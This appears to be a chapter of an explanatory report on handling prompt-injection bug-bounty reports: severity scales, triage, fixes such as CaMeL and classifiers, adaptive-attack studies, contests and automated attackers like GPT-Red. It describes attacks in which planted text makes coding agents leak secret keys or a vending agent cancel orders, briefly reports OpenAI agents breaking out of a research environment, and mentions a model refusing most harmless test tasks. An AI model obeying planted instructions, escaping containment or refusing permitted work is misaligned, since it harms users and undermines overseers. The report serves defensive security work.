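This classification has no Moderate or Low rating for prompt injection, so an injection is either rated at least Important or treated as a content issue. Most disagreements will therefore be about whether the attacker did more than change an answer, for example when an injection puts a phishing link in a summary.

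Microsoft's severity ratings depend more on what the victim has to do than on how many people the attack can reach. Microsoft rates a zero-click injection that steals one person's mail as Critical, but rates making the model reveal another user's confidential input as only Important, even though that attack crosses between accounts and might work against many people. If the leak came from a missing access check instead of the model, Microsoft would use its separate classification for online services. The severity table also doesn't include success rate, although Microsoft says it considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

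Other severity scales give different results. In HackerOne's example table, taking over an account through an assistant is Critical, and making the assistant change another user's settings is High. HackerOne rates revealing a hidden system prompt as High, or Low if the prompt contains nothing sensitive, whereas Microsoft excludes it. Researchers can't assume that one company's rating will apply at another, so a company should publish examples from its own product.

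### Finding an owner

The last step is to assign the report to the team responsible for the failed safeguard. For the mailbox attack, that is the team that runs the email tool, because it can add a confirmation step. The team that trains the model should also get a copy, but if the report were assigned only to that team, it might stay open for months even though a simple fix was available.

For some reports, it's unclear who should fix the problem because the company thinks the user is responsible. GitHub says its users are responsible for choosing which content to trust, and its examples include "prompt injection via content the user chose to feed to an AI tool". If an attack depends on that choice, GitHub generally doesn't consider it a bypass of its security.

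### A dispute over three coding agents

GitHub had already faced a disagreement about this kind of attack. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Instructions planted in comments, titles or descriptions on GitHub made the agents reveal the secret keys of the project they were working on. All three companies confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500.

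Anthropic received a report of the attack in October 2025 and asked whether it could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub access tokens. After Guan confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation. The $100 award matches the token amount Anthropic pays for documentation-only fixes, though here it also changed the tool.

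GitHub first closed the report, saying this was a known issue without significant security risk and that staff couldn't reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him. It still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation", but said the report had "sparked some great internal discussions" and that it was looking for ways to restrict the exposure.

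More broadly, Guan complains that the companies blocked parts of the attack without changing the design that made it possible. The agents still read text from strangers while having access to secret keys and powerful tools. None of the companies published an advisory or a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws), so people using older versions might never find out they were exposed.

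GitHub has a reasonable case for paying less if its records show that it already knew about the limitation. Its argument that users choose what to trust is weaker. The victim had to assign an issue to Copilot, but the malicious instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display. Guan also got past three of GitHub's technical protections, and GitHub says that reports of ways around its security controls are among the most valuable it receives. The other two agents could start automatically when a stranger posted something, so their users might not have made any choice.

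Anthropic's $100 payment is harder to defend because the company itself rated the attack's severity at 9.4. An award can depend on novelty and on what the company designed the product to withstand, as well as on the harm an attack can do. But researchers who are paid so little for a report rated so severe will find it hard to predict what their next one might earn. Companies could avoid some of these disputes by recording severity, novelty and eligibility separately and telling the researcher which of them reduced the award.

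### When reports arrive faster than staff can check them

Triagers have less time for this kind of analysis as the number of reports grows. HackerOne (2025) announced that valid AI reports on its platform rose by 210% in the year to June 2025, and valid reports of prompt injection by 540%. The number of programmes that covered AI or had received a valid AI report rose by 270%, to 1,121. Valid AI reports per programme therefore fell by about 16%, while valid prompt injection reports per programme rose by about 73%.

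HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) adds that total rewards for valid AI reports rose by 339%, so the average reward rose by about 42%. Security problems such as prompt injection made up 65% of the increase in AI reports, and safety problems made up the rest. HackerOne's announcement doesn't give the number of prompt injection reports, so their 540% increase may have started from a small base.

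HackerOne (2026) says valid AI reports rose by 222% over two years, hardly more than the rise it had previously announced for a single year. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled in two years, according to Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026). In the earlier figures, that number had nearly quadrupled in one year. HackerOne has probably changed what it counts, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures whether growth has slowed.

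The evidence that triage is under pressure is more consistent. HackerOne found that the number of valid reports waiting for a fix rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62. Security leaders in its survey said it took an average of 30 hours to validate a critical finding. These figures cover all kinds of flaws, and HackerOne sells services to deal with the problem.

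The problem was worse at curl, where most reports were wrong. The project's founder announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) that its bounty, open since April 2019, would stop on 31 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026), more than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% were. The team also received twice as many reports in 2025 as in 2024, and each took longer to check.

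In one 16-hour period in January 2026, curl received seven reports. Stenberg wrote in his weekly note of 16 January that some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability. When he asked some researchers follow-up questions, they appeared to paste them into an AI system and send back its answer. Curl is conventional software, so its experience doesn't show how many prompt injection reports are valid. eWEEK reported that about one in ten submissions to Meta's bounty for its Muse agent was valid.

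GitHub kept its bounty but made it more selective. From 27 July 2026 it replaced its ranges of awards with fixed amounts and opened a permanent invitation-only programme with higher ones, as GitHub (2026) explained:

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

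Researchers qualify for GitHub's higher awards with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Those without a strong enough record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions to the public programme. GitHub cut public awards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub kept the old terms for reports already waiting.

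Limits on submissions can also delay real findings. Apple capped the number of reports a researcher can have open, and anyone who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days. The security company Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 exploits in three weeks, but the cap initially blocked the company from reporting five of them, according to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. One of those five was a serious flaw in macOS. Researchers can ask Apple for a higher limit, which helps if they know to ask before they have something urgent to report.

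Ng reports that HackerOne now requires researchers to verify their identity and uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. Automatically closing prompt injection reports is riskier than automatically closing spam, because two reports with almost the same wording can reveal flaws in different safeguards, as reports A and D might.

Strict submission limits also increase the harm to researchers when a triager rejects an injection that works only some of the time. An attack that works 40% of the time will fail three tries in a row about 22% of the time. If the triager rejected the report after those three failures, a newcomer to GitHub's programme would have used one of four submissions on a real flaw and received nothing. Before closing a severe report as not reproducible, the triager should ask for the researcher's record of attempts and run enough new ones to test the reported success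 rate.

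## Fixing a reported injection and testing the fix

Suppose a company has accepted a report of the mailbox attack, with the hidden text on a web page instead of in an email. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the agent sends private mail to a stranger. The company can try to make the system recognise and ignore such text, or limit what the agent can do if it follows the text.

### Recognising the attack

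The quickest fix is a filter that searches incoming pages for the reported text and removes it. This stops exact copies and barely affects users, so it's a sensible stopgap while engineers work on a better fix. But an attacker can get past it by rephrasing a sentence.

A classifier can catch some rewordings because engineers train it on many examples of injections and ordinary text. It is less reliable when an injection looks like ordinary text. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than simple commands to override the model's instructions. A page can present the theft as a routine step in the user's task, in words that would be harmless on another site.

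Injection classifiers burden users with false alarms. Suppose a company's agents read a million pages a day, ten of which contain injections. A classifier that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pages would stop nine attacks and interrupt about 10,000 legitimate tasks. The company could make the classifier less sensitive, but would then miss more attacks.

The company can also retrain the model on the reported attack and variations of it. Users see no extra warnings, and the model may also resist related wordings. But retraining is slower than adding a filter, can make the model refuse legitimate requests, and leaves gaps where there were few training examples. For example, OpenAI hardened GPT-5.6 with an automated attacker, but *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that this attacker had less training on attacks that involve images or take several turns.

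### Testing against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, two of them aimed mainly at jailbreaks and the rest at prompt injection. The defences were of four kinds:

- extra instructions, such as Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text
- models retrained on known attacks
- classifiers that screen text going into or out of the model
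- hidden checks, such as MELON, which runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times.

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker learn from each failure. In their search attack, a language model wrote hidden text, received the agent's response and a score for how close the attempt had come to succeeding, and then wrote a new version. It could repeat this up to 800 times per scenario. Other attacks used reinforcement learning or calculated which changes to the text would help most. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

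Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table shows results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a widely used test environment with simulated email, messaging and travel tools.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Extra instructions | 28% | 99% | 75% |
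| Prompt Sandwiching | Extra instructions | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text from untrusted text, barely slowed the attacker, raising the median number of attempts before the first success from 13 to 14. PIGuard gave the best protection, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Retraining on known attacks worked no better. Fixed attacks had a reported 2% success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

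A company that tests only with fixed attacks can also miss a problem completely. On GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

Human testers and the search attack both tried 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many people could try each scenario but the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75% of them, only slightly more than the search attack.

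These attackers had some advantages that a criminal would lack, such as seeing a classifier's confidence score. But anyone can open an account with a consumer assistant and practise attacks on it, so a criminal could realistically make hundreds of attempts.

Later work partly supports these results. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that a similar search method succeeded 45% of the time against a small open model but only about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Attacks developed on small models also failed against GPT-5, which suggests that attackers need to develop their attacks on the product they are targeting.

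*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence set-ups, trying to extract secrets embedded in the system. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it prevented all leaks, over 15,000 attacks. Code can find a known password in an answer fairly easily, but it would have more trouble recognising a paraphrase of a private email.

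The strongest evidence that retraining helps comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents attack a model in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts at each. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the attacks in only 1% of the scenarios, compared with 66% for the newer and larger Gemini 4 Argon.

The tests measured the models with Google's other defences switched off, and the attackers tried to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. In a smaller test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The full product was therefore much harder to attack than the model alone, though the two tests used different scenarios and very different numbers of attempts.

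The result also depended on which model ran the attack. Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when the attacker was a weaker Gemini model, but in 87% of scenarios when the attacker was Argon itself. A company that reports a low attack success rate therefore needs to record which attacker it used, because a fix that works now may fail against next year's models.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

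For the stolen mail, the simplest safeguard outside the model is to ask the user to confirm before anything is sent. The agent prepares the message, and the product shows the recipient and contents and waits for approval. Ordinary code enforces the wait, so the hidden text can't bypass it. The attacker can still succeed if the page gives the user a plausible reason to approve, or if the user approves without reading.

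Each confirmation request also interrupts the user, and people who see 20 a day are likely to stop reading them. The company could ask only when the agent writes to a new address or includes text from the mailbox.

Requiring confirmation for emails doesn't block other ways to steal data. The hidden text could tell the agent to open a web address containing the stolen mail, as in the EchoLeak attack. OpenAI has built a safeguard against this for its agents, but guarantees only that it prevents the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". It doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. This narrow guarantee is useful because engineers can test it.

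Removing a permission is more reliable than asking the user for approval, because the user can't approve the theft by mistake. If the agent can't open the mailbox while it's reading unfamiliar pages, the reported attack fails whatever the page contains. But the agent can also no longer check a hotel's website against a booking email in one task.

A company can set narrower permissions, so that an agent can email only certain people or use a tool only for certain tasks, though attackers can still misuse whatever the rules allow. Progent, one such system, uses a language model to help adjust its rules to the task. Its developers report that adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5–4.2% of the time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an independent test on a weaker open model, also found that attacks succeeded less often with Progent on.

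### Separating untrusted content from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted content away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose the user asks an agent to read a web page and email a summary to Carol. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes the main parts, and they would handle this request as follows:

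1. A planning model reads the user's request but never sees the page. It writes a short program that fetches the page, has it summarised and emails the summary to Carol.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the page and stores the text where the planning model can't read it.
3. A second model, in quarantine, writes the summary. It has no tools, so if hidden text fools it, it can only return a bad summary.
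4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy written in code, which allows or blocks the action.

The reported attack fails at the first step. The program contains no instruction to open the mailbox, and the page can't add one.

The labels and policies protect against attacks that change the data the program uses without changing the program itself. If the user asks the agent to send a contract to the address on a company's website, an attacker who can edit the site can substitute another address. The agent would then follow the right plan but send the contract to the wrong person. A policy can block this if the new recipient has no right to read the contract. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL prevents,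 and reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks.

CaMeL's original evaluation counted two injections as successful, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains why neither was a clear failure of CaMeL. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document, so following the document was the task. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic check wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

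*The LLMbda Calculus* also reran CaMeL and found a much larger drop in completed tasks. With CaMeL's policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL's usefulness therefore depends heavily on whether someone can write policies that block thefts and still allow ordinary work.

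Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, averaged over five models, and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The 0.2% rate is far better than the 138 of 141, probably because these attacks mostly tried to add new actions, which CaMeL prevents even without policies.

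All the remaining successful attacks exploited the same gap. One agent treated a web page or database entry as untrusted, but then included its text in a request to a second agent, which took the whole request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by making agents send instructions and untrusted data separately, and no attack then succeeded. They used the benchmark's fixed attacks, which GPT-5.5 resisted even without CaMeL, so the design is a better reason to trust the result than the score is.

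On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Sending instructions and data separately lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. A planner that can't see the data has to anticipate what it will look like, and stronger models seem to be better at this.

This is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to prepare for every button and pop-up in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with many alternative branches. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer tasks.

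Foerster and colleagues also found a way around this design and call it branch steering. An attacker shows the agent a fake cookie notice, and the agent follows the branch its planner wrote for real cookie notices and ends up at the attacker's site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA that checks the agent's web requests and tool calls. The paper does not resolve how to judge the meaning of free text inside an otherwise valid request, such as private details in the body of a permitted email.

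Google's Chrome browser uses a looser version of the idea. Google says CaMeL partly inspired the browser's User Alignment Critic, a separate model. According to Google Cloud, the critic sees only a description of each proposed action and vetoes any that don't fit the user's goal. The agent then has to make a new plan, and after repeated failures it hands control back to the user, according to 9to5Google. Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can use for a task and asks the user to confirm some actions, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

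Chrome's main planning model still reads the page, which CaMeL's planner never does. Hidden text can therefore influence what the agent proposes, and the user depends on the critic to detect it. In return, the agent can handle pages that nobody could have planned for. The critic should easily detect an email to a stranger when the user asked only for a summary, but a wrong address would be harder to detect if the user had asked the agent to email someone.

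### When to close the report

A company could close the report on the stolen mail once it has met four conditions:

1. The theft fails even when engineers give the agent's tools the harmful command themselves.
2. The original attack and a set of new variants succeed less often than a limit the company chose before testing.
3. The agent still completes ordinary tasks about as often as before, with few false alarms.
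4. The same tests run after every update to the model, its tools or its permissions, and a failure reopens the report.

The first condition applies David C's advice to assume that the attacker can use the agent's tools directly. Engineers can therefore request the email themselves and check whether the product sends it without approval. They should also try other ways to achieve the same effect, such as opening a web address or sharing a file. These tests produce the same result each time, as they would for a conventional flaw.

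A change to the model alone can't meet this condition. If that is the only change, the company should record the report as mitigated instead of fixed, and keep the underlying weakness listed as open.

The more times testers repeat an attack after a fix, the stronger the evidence from a clean result. If the attack fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeating the original attack also doesn't show whether the fix blocks other wordings, however many times testers run it.

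After engineers have finished the fix, someone who knows how it works should write new variants of the reported injection, using several techniques. The company also has to keep these variants out of the training data, or the test will measure only what the model has memorised. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that worked on one set of tests often failed on others, and that attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded much more often than fixed ones.

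Tests for false alarms should include legitimate requests that resemble the attack, such as forwarding a bill to a new accountant. The tests should also match real use as closely as possible. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo. They suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks. If so, the result is weak evidence of how often it would refuse real users.

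Retesting matters because a newer model isn't always more resistant. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted one attacker in 77% of scenarios, while the older Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted it in 82%. The newer model did slightly better against two stronger attackers. These differences are too small to show a real decline, but a company that assumed every update was an improvement would not notice one.

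### When to pay for a variant

After the fix, another researcher reports a page that achieves the same theft in different words. The company could refuse to pay because it already knew about the attack, but the new report may show that the fix doesn't work. A fair policy would depend on what the variant reveals:

| What the new report shows | Award |
|---|---|
| The same technique, reported before the company released its fix | None, as a duplicate |
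| The same technique, working about as often as the company's own tests predicted | None |
| The same technique, working much more often than the tests predicted | Part of the award |
| A new technique that gets past a fix to the model | Full award |
| Any wording that gets past a safeguard in code | Full award |

Suppose the company retrained its model and measured a remaining attack success rate of 3%. It would learn nothing new from a rewording that works 3% of the time, but one that works 60% of the time would show that its tests missed something important, even if the technique is familiar. The company would have to record its measurements before the new report arrives, or it could claim afterwards that it had expected the result.

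If a company pays another award for each new way around a narrow fix, a more thorough fix may be cheaper. A company that never pays for such variants has less reason to fix the underlying design, which is what Aonan Guan wanted the makers of the three coding agents to do.

Paying for variants can also encourage researchers to hold some back. Someone who finds five could report one, wait for the fix, then report the next. The company can discourage this by paying a bonus for variants submitted with the original report and by paying the same researcher to attack the fix before release.

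## Choosing between bounties, competitions and automated testing

Besides waiting for bounty reports, a company can find prompt injections by holding a competition in which people attack a fixed set of tasks. It can also build an automated attacker, a model that writes injections and tries them on the company's own agents.

| | Bounty | Competition | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches | Outside researchers, who choose their own targets | Hundreds or thousands of people working on the same tasks | A model that the developer runs |
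| What they can reach | The live product, from their own accounts | Usually simulated agents with invented data | Copies of the developer's agents, sometimes including their private reasoning |
| What the company pays for | Valid new reports | The most, first or fastest successes | Computing power and staff |
| What the company learns | A few flaws in depth | Which techniques work, and on which models | How often attacks succeed before and after a change |

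### Two competitions on simulated agents

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's 44 scenarios. Each had an agent, simulated tools and a rule that participants tried to make the agent break. In one scenario, a user got a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Participants didn't know which of the 22 models they were attacking.

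In one competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of harmful behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, with 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct attacks. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model.

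Microsoft's contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), focused on one type of product, an email assistant. Each participant wrote an email to a simulated user. They won a level if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences missed it, and the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which stage had failed, but couldn't see what the assistant wrote.

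After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks, and opened a second phase. In total, 839 people sent 461,640 emails, of which 208,095 were distinct. About 29,000 of the distinct emails made the assistant call its email tool correctly, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defences.

Microsoft would have learned little about the 26,000 failed attacks from a bounty, because researchers normally report only attacks that work from start to finish. Abdelnabi and colleagues could compare the defences because they had the failed attacks as well. Text classifiers caught 60–68% of attacks, while a language model that judged each email caught 99.4%.

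### Later contests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a third contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Gray Swan first held in late 2025. Attackers usually also had to hide the attack from the user. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

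| | Agent red-teaming contest | LLMail-Inject | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | March–April 2025 | December 2024–April 2025, in two phases | Late 2025 |
| Target | 22 models in 44 scenarios | One simulated email assistant, running on two models | 13 models in 41 scenarios |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 839 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 461,640 | 271,588 |
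| Successes | More than 62,000 | About 3,000 distinct emails | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | Cash for solving levels early and for harder levels | $40,000 |

In the Arena, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

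Gray Swan repeated the Arena five times between the first quarter of 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. The report also describes a three-week public "bug bounty" for indirect injections, which Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. It targets production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. This format combines a contest's fixed schedule with a bounty's more realistic targets and could expose weaknesses that tests with simulated tools miss.

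### Whether attacks transfer between models

Attacks often transferred between models, but mostly from stronger to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus.

In the agent red-teaming contest, one attack worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B with only the description of the harmful task changed. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

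Attacks from LLMail-Inject transferred to newer models and to other kinds of work. When replayed, they succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 47% against GPT-5 mini. They also succeeded 37% of the time against a simple coding agent, although participants had written them for an email assistant.

A company can therefore learn from attacks on its competitors' models, particularly the more resistant ones. But the contest organizers shared their data differently. Microsoft's team published all the attacks from its contest. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's models and on open-weight models, and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes. It published only 95 attacks, all on Qwen, and none of them had worked on a closed model.

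The results of a large contest can still depend on a few people. The most widely successful attack in the Arena worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 versions came from one participant. Organizers may therefore gain more from one person with a new idea than from another 400 participants.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker that targets the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs a copy of the agent on it. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. The attacker can repeat this several times before submitting a final version.

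OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. The attacker also has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show them.

The attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps, including the resignation email. OpenAI says some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports. The company retrained the agent on the new attacks, released the new version to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it. But the announcement gives one worked example and no count of the attacks found, so outsiders can't tell how productive the search was.

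OpenAI trained its later attacker, GPT-Red, alongside several defending models, rewarding the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. The GPT-Red paper reports that in early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against several defenders encouraged it to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

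OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the first Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target, and GPT-Red succeeded substantially more often than the human participants had. In the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, humans outperformed an automated search. But OpenAI was testing its own attacker on its own model, and it notes that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red has missed.

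GPT-Red also had a narrower task than a bounty researcher. In training, OpenAI usually chose where the injection would go and what it had to achieve. A bounty researcher has to notice, for example, that a calendar invitation reaches the agent, and then work out what an attacker could gain from that.

Automated attackers can quickly make a contest's results out of date. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. After correcting one grading mistake, the company found that the model resisted every human-written attack from the first Arena. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts when the product's other safeguards were not in place.

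GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI-run vending machine business in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent the live agent a message with false details that made it seem to come from an administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order. The cancellation was a cross-user attack, which was possible because the agent controlled everyone's orders.

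### Automated searches for ordinary flaws

An attacker that writes injections will usually miss a server that forgets to check who owns a record. OpenAI looks for flaws like this with what it calls the Defense Factory, a system of AI agents that search its code and services. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes five stages:

1. The agents list the company's systems and the team that owns each one.
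2. They scan the code and combine their findings with existing vulnerability reports.
3. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the service.
4. They assign confirmed flaws to a team.
5. They write and test a fix. People review important changes, and a separate check confirms that the released fix works.

The Defense Factory grew out of a short security sprint in which more than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to the work. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

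The agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates, so automated searching produces duplicates just as bounties do. They reproduced 19.5% of findings in a running system, and the false-positive rate after this test was 0.81%. Sending engineers every finding without the test would probably waste much of their time. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings or say how many involved its consumer agents, so these percentages can't show how well the system protects ChatGPT users.

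In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems would join its next sprint and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses and test existing protections. Cathedral had recently entered some of Anthropic's internal systems through third-party software as part of a bug bounty, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its models' weights. Inviting such a team combines outsiders' ideas with access that a bounty wouldn't give them.

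Capable automated attackers also need containment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI agents combined several weaknesses to break into the company's research systems and another company's live systems. A developer that runs such agents continuously has to test their isolation as carefully as the product they are attacking.

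### Which method suits which attack

The table rates each method by what its searchers can access and how organisers judge success. No study has compared all four methods on one product.

| What the company wants to find | Bounty | Competition | Automated attacker | Automated code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections that harm one user | Good for unusual routes into the real product | Good for new techniques | Good for volume and success rates | Finds missing safeguards around the model |
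| Injections that persist or spread | Possible between the researcher's own accounts | Only if the organiser simulates memory or several agents | Possible in a sealed copy | Can find where the product stores and forwards text |
| Misuse of an agent with power over other accounts | Good, with two test accounts | Shows whether the model refuses | Shows whether the model refuses | Shows whether code checks the request |
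| Breaks in the isolation boundary | Good for access checks, riskier for shared machines | Rarely possible | Unlikely if it can only write injections | Good, with source code and a realistic copy |

Competitions rarely test isolation between real accounts, partly because the simulated agents have no real accounts. In the medical scenario, the attack crossed from one patient to another, but the only protection was that the model was supposed to follow its rules. The contest showed that the model can fail, but it couldn't test access checks in the records system because the system had none.

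Moving the contest to a live product would be dangerous. Bounty rules require researchers to stop as soon as they see another person's data, but a contest rewards people for succeeding quickly and often. With hundreds of people trying to break the same server, one success could expose real customers' data before the organiser could react.

Isolation flaws are also awkward to score in a competition. The organiser has to define success for each task in advance, but a researcher who escapes a virtual machine may reach something nobody listed. If the flaw is a missing access check, everyone can repeat it once one person has found it, and the company would learn nothing from thousands of further successes. A company could build a private copy of its product with invented accounts, but a configuration mistake in the live system might not exist in the copy.

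Some attacks need a mix of skills that none of the narrower methods provides. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent with OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers found two conventional flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

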